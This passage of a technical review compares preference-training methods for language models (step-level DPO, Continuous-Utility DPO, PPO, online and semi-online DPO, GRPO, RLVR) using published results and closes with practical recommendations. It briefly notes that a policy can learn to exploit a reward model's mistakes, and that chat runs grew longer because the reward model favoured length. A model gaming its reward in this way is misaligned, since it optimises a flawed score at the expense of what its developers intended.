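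The paper uses McNemar's test, which counts only the problems that one model solves and the other doesn't, and marks 15 of 28 comparisons with Step-DPO as significant. Some of these are surprising, such as a lead of 0.3 points on MATH, which is about 15 problems. Even allowing for rounding, that lead can be significant only if the two models disagree on no more than about 3% of the 5,000 problems. That would be remarkably close agreement after four more epochs of training, so the smallest leads are best treated as ties.

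### Choosing an approach before the first step

A solution can also fail without an obvious wrong step, because the model chose an approach that did not lead to the answer. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) trained on this choice separately. For each of 450 problems, they prompted a model to use eight strategies, such as working backwards or checking each result. A Qwen 2.5 7B judge scored every solution from 0 to 1 for correctness, efficiency and coherence.

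The first of two training phases pairs the best strategy's solution with the solution from each of the other seven. The second compares solutions that use the same strategy, mostly an original and the model's revision of it. The scores let the team rank two wrong solutions when one contains more sound reasoning, which they could not do by checking only the final answers.

They compared this method with Step-DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The figures are accuracy in percent on three sets of advanced mathematics problems:

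| Training | DeepMath | HARDMath2 | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 42.1 | 38.5 |
| Step-DPO | 66.8 | 44.3 | 40.1 |
| Continuous-Utility DPO | 69.8 | 48.7 | 44.2 |
| Both | 71.9 | 51.2 | 46.3 |

On average, Step-DPO added 2.1 points, Continuous-Utility DPO 6.0 and the combination 8.2. The combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, which fits the idea that the two methods correct different failures. But each test has only 150 problems, which gives a standard error of about 4 points. Averaging scores over three training runs reduces the randomness from training but not the uncertainty from so few problems. Mohsin and colleagues conclude that the choice of strategy is the main bottleneck. Their results make that plausible for this model, but their method also trains on how well each strategy is carried out, so the comparison doesn't isolate the choice of strategy.

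### What counts as a step?

In the baker's solution, each line is a step and the first error makes the answer wrong. Long reasoning traces are less orderly. A model may try an idea, reach a contradiction, go back and start again, within one paragraph or over several pages.

Step-DPO avoids the issue by requiring the model to number its steps. Lu and colleagues discard any chosen solution that contains words such as "error" or "apologies", so their correct examples contain little backtracking. Both choices suit short solutions, but either could remove some of the checking and revision that a modern reasoning model was trained to do.

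GPO splits longer traces into steps at line breaks and merges any piece shorter than 30 words with the one before. It allows at most 15 steps for preference training and puts any remaining text in the last one. In a 7,500-word trace whose first 14 steps average 60 words, the last step would hold almost 90% of the text, so GPO couldn't select an important turning point in the middle. On a set of long-context reasoning problems, Yu and colleagues grouped several pieces of text into each step and scored 36.0%, 7 points above DPO. Broader steps can evidently still be useful, though they locate the critical moment less precisely.

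Backtracking also makes the first error a doubtful target for training. Suppose the model writes "63 × 3 = $189", corrects the sales to $27 because the price is per bag, and then adds the $5 cost instead of subtracting it. Step-DPO's rule would select the multiplication, which the model had already fixed, rather than the later mistake that caused the wrong answer. The rule could even discourage useful exploration, such as trying a small number to look for a pattern.

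Success rates handle this case better. If the model recovers from the multiplication error in 90% of continuations, the estimated success rate hardly falls at that step, but it drops sharply when the model adds the cost and moves on. A developer could place step boundaries where the success rate changes, instead of at line breaks. Finding those points would require many continuations, each of which might be thousands of tokens long. With only four per point, most of the apparent changes would be noise.

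## Choosing between DPO and online reinforcement learning

Most step-level methods sample many extra solutions, turn them into a fixed set of pairs, then train with DPO. A developer who has enough compute for this could also keep sampling while the model trains, as PPO and GRPO do. Whether that is worth the extra effort depends on the developer's resources.

The choice between DPO and online reinforcement learning depends partly on whether a program can score new outputs. A team that wants better advertising copy and has human comparisons of existing drafts can train on those pairs with DPO. Online training would need a reward model, because no program can tell which slogan is better, and the policy might learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. If a team instead has mathematics problems with known answers, a program can score any number of new solutions with little compute, and training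 on a fixed set of pairs would leave most of that feedback unused.

Offline training is also simpler to engineer. If the model generates its own preference pairs, one pass over the prompts takes the same number of responses offline as online, but offline the developer can generate them all beforehand on whatever machines are free. Online generation has to keep pace with training, which usually requires separate processors and software that copies the latest weights to them.

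### DPO against PPO in 2024

The original DPO paper's comparison with PPO was weak, and two groups soon ran better ones. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compared PPO with ordinary DPO and with iterative DPO, in which the latest model writes new pairs for each round. They used Llama 2 7B for dialogue and safety, and Code Llama 34B for programming contests:

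| Test | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safe answers (%) | 52.1 | 95.8 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| APPS, introductory problems (%) | 38.6 | – | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| APPS, competition problems (%) | 3.9 | – | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| CodeContests (%) | 15.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 22.4 |

The safety scores of PPO and iterative DPO look equal, but PPO's answers were far more helpful. PPO scored +1.69 for helpfulness and iterative DPO scored −2.96, on a scale where an existing safety-trained model scores 0.

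The programming results are harder to trust. DPO's score of zero means that the run had failed, and the team saw it produce meaningless snippets. PPO also did badly at first, solving 18.0% of the introductory problems, less than half the SFT model's score. Normalising the advantages, using much larger batches and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised this to 44.4%. For DPO, the team studied the effects of the starting model and the data, so the table may be comparing a carefully tuned PPO with a DPO that needed similar tuning.

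Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran a more even comparison. They started from Tülu 2 13B and used five preference datasets, with at most 60,908 pairs from each. The same pairs trained either the DPO policy or PPO's reward model. The first column of figures gives the average over 11 benchmarks, and the others give PPO's score minus DPO's:

| Dataset | Average, DPO → PPO | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety |
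|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 → 57.3 | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 → 55.9 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 |
| Anthropic dialogue | 57.8 → 57.9 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | 58.4 → 58.7 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 → 62.2 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 |

PPO outperformed DPO on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points. The paper lists safety among PPO's main strengths, with an average gain of 2.3 points, but nearly all of that gain comes from the Chatbot Arena dataset, where DPO training made the model much less safe. The coding gain is more consistent across datasets. PPO-trained models were also far more likely to show their working on mathematics problems, which may account for some of the gain in reasoning.

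Data mattered much more than the algorithm. Switching DPO's training data from Chatbot Arena to UltraFeedback raised the average score by 6.3 points, nine times PPO's average advantage over DPO. Unlike DPO, PPO uses a separate reward model, which can also be improved. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised GSM8K accuracy from 53.0% to 58.0%, but the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8.

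### Offline, semi-online and online DPO

Both comparisons of PPO with DPO changed the loss and the source of the responses at the same time. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated these two factors in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the DPO loss and varied how often they refreshed the copy of the model that wrote the responses. Offline DPO used only the starting model's responses, online DPO refreshed the copy after every update, and semi-online DPO refreshed it every 5, 10 or 100 updates. They also ran GRPO online.

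For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and each DPO pair combined a random correct solution with a random wrong one. For chat, a reward model called Athene-RM-8B scored the responses, and the best and worst formed the pair. GPT-4o judged the chat scores below:

| Training | MATH, 500 problems (%) | NuminaMath (%) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | ArenaHard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
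| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online, every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online, every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online, every 5 updates | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

(The paper's chat table has two column headings swapped. The figures here follow its error margins and a second table that repeats some of the results.)

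Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well. GRPO scored higher on ArenaHard with this judge, but lower when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. Offline DPO trailed both by 4 to 5 points on MATH and 20 to 23 on AlpacaEval 2. Refreshing the model every 100 updates was enough to close the gap in mathematics, which is useful for generating responses in large batches.

The chat gap is probably exaggerated. Those runs used only 1,000 prompts, so one pass took 32 updates, and training could last 1,500 updates. Offline DPO may have gone over the same prompts up to 47 times with responses from the original model, while the online runs saw new responses on each pass. The team kept each run's best checkpoint, which limits the damage from repetition but doesn't give offline DPO more data.

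Online DPO had troubles of its own:

- Runs often diverged suddenly. Raising a small constant in the Adam optimiser, epsilon, made this less common.
- Refreshing only every 100 updates was too unstable for chat with the settings they used.
- In mathematics, responses could collapse to very short ones if the reference model stayed frozen, so the team updated it along with the generating copy.
- In chat, responses grew longer because the reward model favoured length. The team corrected for length when choosing checkpoints.
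- On mathematics, the policy became much more certain of each next token, under GRPO as well as DPO. Adding a term to the loss to prevent this did not reliably work.

The extra SFT term that had helped Pang and colleagues so much did not help here. The chosen responses' log-probabilities did not fall much in these runs, so there was little decline for the term to prevent.

A developer who wants a model to do well at both mathematics and chat also has to consider the order of training. Online DPO on chat alone lowered the MATH score from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on mathematics first and then chat left the score at 33.3%, erasing the gains from the first stage. Mixing both kinds of prompt in every batch gave 57.3% on MATH and 65.6% on AlpacaEval 2, about as good as training on each kind alone.

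### Does the fixed data cover too little?

The usual explanation for offline DPO's deficit is poor coverage, meaning that the preference pairs include too little of what the policy might write. A policy can fit its pairs and still give most of its probability to a response that nobody compared. Suppose the reference model gives such a response a probability of 1% and the policy gives it 90%. PPO would sample the response and subtract β × log 90 = 4.5β from its reward, because the policy makes it 90 times as likely as the reference model does. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that any policy PPO could find by fully optimising a fitted reward model also minimises DPO's loss, but that DPO's loss has other minimisers that PPO would not produce.

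Their safety experiments give this some support. They began with a model trained on general instructions, which answered safely 41.6% of the time. DPO on a safety dataset raised this to only 55.4%, while PPO reached 99.5% from the same starting model. Running SFT on the dataset's safe responses before DPO, so that the reference model had been trained on similar text, raised the score to 71.8%. Discarding pairs whose responses were both safe or both unsafe then raised it to 95.8%. This 24-point gain is larger than the one from SFT, and it seems to reflect the problem with similar pairs described earlier more than a lack of coverage.

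In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, the starting model generated the responses in the offline pairs, so the pairs covered its behaviour well at first, but the policy's outputs became less like them during training. Coverage can therefore be a problem even when the pairs start out on-policy, if training goes on long enough.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, doubt that coverage is the full explanation. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the same DPO loss, settings and SFT checkpoint for every run. For the "online" runs, they first trained a reward model on the original human pairs. The policy then generated 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new pair. (This is one round of iterative DPO, since they did not resample from the updated policy during training.)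 GPT-4o judged the summaries from models trained on the new pairs to be better than those from models trained on the human pairs. Training on the new pairs also improved a model that had already been trained with DPO on the human pairs.

This is odd, because the reward model was trained on the same pairs as DPO, so its new labels add no human judgments. Swamy and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, both methods produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards.

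The researchers tested several explanations for the benefit of online training. Longer training wasn't the cause, because the online runs used the same number of updates. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the new pairs hardly changed the win rate, so a larger supply of samples didn't seem to be the cause. Reducing the variety of the human data didn't remove the benefit either. When the SFT model wrote all the pairs and GPT-4o labelled them, a second stage still improved the DPO policy. The separate reward model did learn the preferences better, ranking held-out pairs more accurately than DPO's implicit reward, although both started from the same network and trained on the same data.

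### Why the implicit reward generalises differently

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause of that difference. An ordinary reward model processes the whole response and converts its final internal vector into a score. These vectors mostly reflect meaning, so training on one pair also changes the scores of responses that say the same thing in other words. The implicit reward is a sum of token log-probabilities, so it depends on the exact wording.

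Suppose the chosen response is "Yes, I agree" and the rejected one is "No, I disagree". Training makes "Yes" more likely as the first word, which can take probability away from "Certainly" and lower its implicit reward, even though it means the same thing.

The team tested this with prompts asking whether the model agreed with a statement. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank four handwritten agreements above four disagreements, with perfect accuracy on new prompts. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the ordinary reward model still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit one was right only about 2% of the time. That is far worse than guessing, so training had made the implicit model favor the paraphrased disagreements.

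They then trained both kinds from six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, on either UltraFeedback or a set of mathematics solutions called RewardMATH:

| Training data | Test data | Ordinary reward model (%) | Implicit reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
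| RewardMATH | New RewardMATH pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit reward did badly when the subject stayed the same but the wording changed. In the fifth row, it was barely better than chance. It did better than the ordinary reward model when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code, so it does not always generalise worse. The paper does not explain this reversal.

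A developer can save a step by using the DPO model to label the next round of preference pairs, but a separate reward model would probably label more pairs correctly for new responses to familiar kinds of prompt.

### Learning to judge before learning to write

Swamy and colleagues' preferred explanation is based on the idea that judging an output is often easier than producing one. A person can check a route through a maze just by seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but finding the route requires the right turn at every junction. Similarly, a fairly simple rule might separate good summaries from bad ones, while a policy that writes good ones has to be more complicated.

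Neural networks tend to learn simple rules from fewer examples than complex ones. On this view, training a reward model first finds a simple rule that fits the preferences, and reinforcement learning then finds a policy that does well by that rule. DPO searches among all policies that fit the pairs, including those that follow no simple rule. The two-stage method narrows the search without new data.

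As evidence that judging summaries is easy, the team used reward models of different sizes to pick the best of several summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy did about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better.

Razin and colleagues reject part of this account. If DPO's implicit reward were less accurate because the model must learn to write answers as well as judge them, it should do poorly on problems where writing answers is much harder than judging them. They tested this on the problem of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Although the implicit reward model could not generate a single valid route, it distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model.

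They also prove that, in general, a policy can separate right answers from wrong ones by a margin δ without making right answers more than e^(δ/β) times as likely as before. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, that factor is about 7. A model that finds the right answer once in a million attempts could therefore learn to rank every right answer above every wrong one and still find it only about seven times in a million.

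The fact that responses are easier to judge than to write doesn't explain why the implicit reward ranks pairs less accurately. It could still explain why policies trained in two stages write better, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge. Their result suggests another possible reason, which is that a policy that has learned which words to prefer may have learned less about what makes a response good.

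### When the policy can't represent the preferences

Swamy and colleagues' proof that DPO and online reinforcement learning reach the same solution assumes that the policy can represent the best solution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* examines what happens when it can't. DPO then finds the closest implicit reward that the policy can express, using a measure of closeness that gives more weight to responses that were compared more often.

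This can go badly wrong, as in a small example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 0 and −2. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy has only one adjustable number, θ, which multiplies A's probability by e^θ and C's by e^(3θ) before the three probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. β is 1, and 98% of the comparisons are between A and B, with 1% for each of the other two pairings.

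Most of DPO's training pairs show that people prefer A to B, and the only way to raise A's probability relative to B's is to increase θ. Even with unlimited labels, DPO's loss is lowest at θ ≈ 0.8. This gives C, the worst response, a probability of 77%, and the average reward falls from −0.33 to −1.39. RLHF would first learn all three rewards correctly, since an unlimited dataset contains plenty of even the rare comparisons. Optimizing for those rewards would then give θ ≈ −0.5, which cuts C's probability to 12% and raises the average reward to 0.09.

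A real language model has billions of parameters, so the effect should be much weaker. None of the studies above measured how much of DPO's deficit it causes. It is most likely to matter for small models, low-rank adapters, and datasets that repeatedly compare the same few kinds of response.

### How close GRPO is to DPO

In spite of all this, online DPO performed about as well as GRPO. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) contains a theorem that helps to explain why. Suppose GRPO samples K solutions to a problem, of which m are correct and n are wrong. Each correct one gets an advantage of √(n/m), and each wrong one gets −√(m/n). Without PPO's clipping or a KL penalty, the update then moves the policy in the direction

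(√(mn) / K) × [average ∇ log π(correct) − average ∇ log π(wrong)]

DPO's update for one pair is

β × σ(−margin) × [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

DPO and GRPO both make correct solutions more likely and wrong ones less likely, and their updates differ only in the positive weight that multiplies this change. GRPO's weight depends on how hard the problem is. It is 0.5 when half the solutions are correct and 0.24 when one in 16 is. DPO's weight depends on how far training has already separated the correct solution from the wrong one in the pair.

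With two solutions, one right and one wrong, GRPO's weight is always 0.5. If online DPO resets the reference model to the current policy before each update, the margin is zero and DPO's weight is 0.5 × β. The two methods then make the same update apart from the factor β, and Adam cancels most of that difference.

If what matters is the comparison between right and wrong solutions, GRPO shouldn't need large groups. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Wu and colleagues tested this in *It Takes Two* and found that GRPO with two responses per prompt matched or beat GRPO with 16 on most reasoning benchmarks. Lanchantin and colleagues also saw no benefit from using more than eight responses in GRPO, or from replacing DPO's single pair with every pairing of right and wrong solutions.

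A drawback of small groups is that they often don't include both a right and a wrong solution to a hard problem. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, two samples include both only 18% of the time, compared with 81% for 16 samples. But the larger group requires eight times as many samples, and eight separate groups of two would produce an average of 1.4 pairs with one right and one wrong solution.

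Ordinary offline DPO is not equivalent to GRPO. Their formulas match only when the current policy generates the responses, whereas offline DPO trains on responses collected beforehand.

### What RLVR added to Olmo 3's written working

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, November 2026) examined how DPO and RLVR affect a model's reasoning, beyond its scores. Dalton gave addition problems with two, four or six digits to three successive versions of Olmo 3 7B Instruct, taken after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR. Each version wrote out its working, which Dalton then gave to each of the other versions, asking for the final answer.

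Reasoning written by the RLVR version of the model raised accuracy more than reasoning written by the SFT or DPO versions, regardless of which version read it. All three versions were about equally good at using the reasoning they were given, so RLVR apparently improved how the model writes reasoning more than how it reads it.

Dalton also blocked the model's attention to individual statements and measured how much its later predictions changed. Statements about carrying a digit influenced those predictions more after either DPO or RLVR than after SFT. After DPO, this greater influence did not bring a comparable gain in accuracy.

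A plausible reason is that RLVR rewards written working only when it leads to the right answer, whereas Olmo 3's DPO stage relied heavily on a judge model's preferences. But the RLVR stage started from the DPO checkpoint, so the study doesn't show what RLVR would have achieved alone. The RLVR version was 6.2 points more accurate when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. This was the only significant gain among the three versions, but it was not significantly larger than the SFT version's gain. The RLVR version also sometimes failed to stop writing on longer sums, and Dalton left unfinished answers out of this comparison.

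### What developers do now

Many recent models use both methods. Lambert's lecture on DPO lists several from late 2025. Liquid AI trained LFM2 with length-normalised DPO on semi-online data and finished with RLVR. Olmo 3 also used DPO before RLVR, and in its developers' own test this order produced a better final model than RLVR alone. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 had an offline stage called Mixed Preference Optimization, which combines DPO with Binary Classifier Optimization, a loss that, like KTO, uses single responses labelled good or bad. A generative reward model scored the data for this stage. Among 2026 models, LLM-jp-4 used DPO on its own responses.

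Lambert believes DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one. He thinks it works best in recipes that combine training data from many teacher models, as Olmo's does, and may help less in cleaner recipes. In his view, most laboratories have the engineers to run other methods that can produce better models, which would explain why DPO comes up so rarely at the frontier.

The controlled comparisons mostly support him on offline DPO. They don't show that the DPO loss causes the shortfall, since online DPO performed about as well as GRPO. The shortfall may also matter little to a small team. In Ivison and colleagues' tests, PPO beat offline DPO by 0.7 points, and better preference data would have gained them several times that. For qualities that no program can check, online training also depends on a reward model, which makes its own errors. None of these comparisons used a policy larger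 than 34 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the largest models.

| Situation | Reasonable first choice | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons, no way to check answers, a small team | Offline DPO | Improve the pairs before changing the algorithm |
| Good responses available from a stronger model | Offline DPO, then RLVR if some tasks are checkable | Compare the final model with one that skipped DPO |
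| A matter of taste, with a good reward model | Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 5 to 10 updates | Growing length; losses in mathematics |
| Checkable answers, but generation and training can't run together | Semi-online DPO, refreshed about every 100 updates | Sudden divergence; collapsing length |
| Checkable answers and a working reinforcement learning system | RLVR with GRPO | Whether groups of 2 to 8 do as well as larger ones |
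| Checkable problems the model almost never solves | Worked solutions from people or a stronger model first | Too few correct samples for either method |
| Both chat and mathematics | One online run that mixes the two | Chat training last can undo the gains in mathematics |
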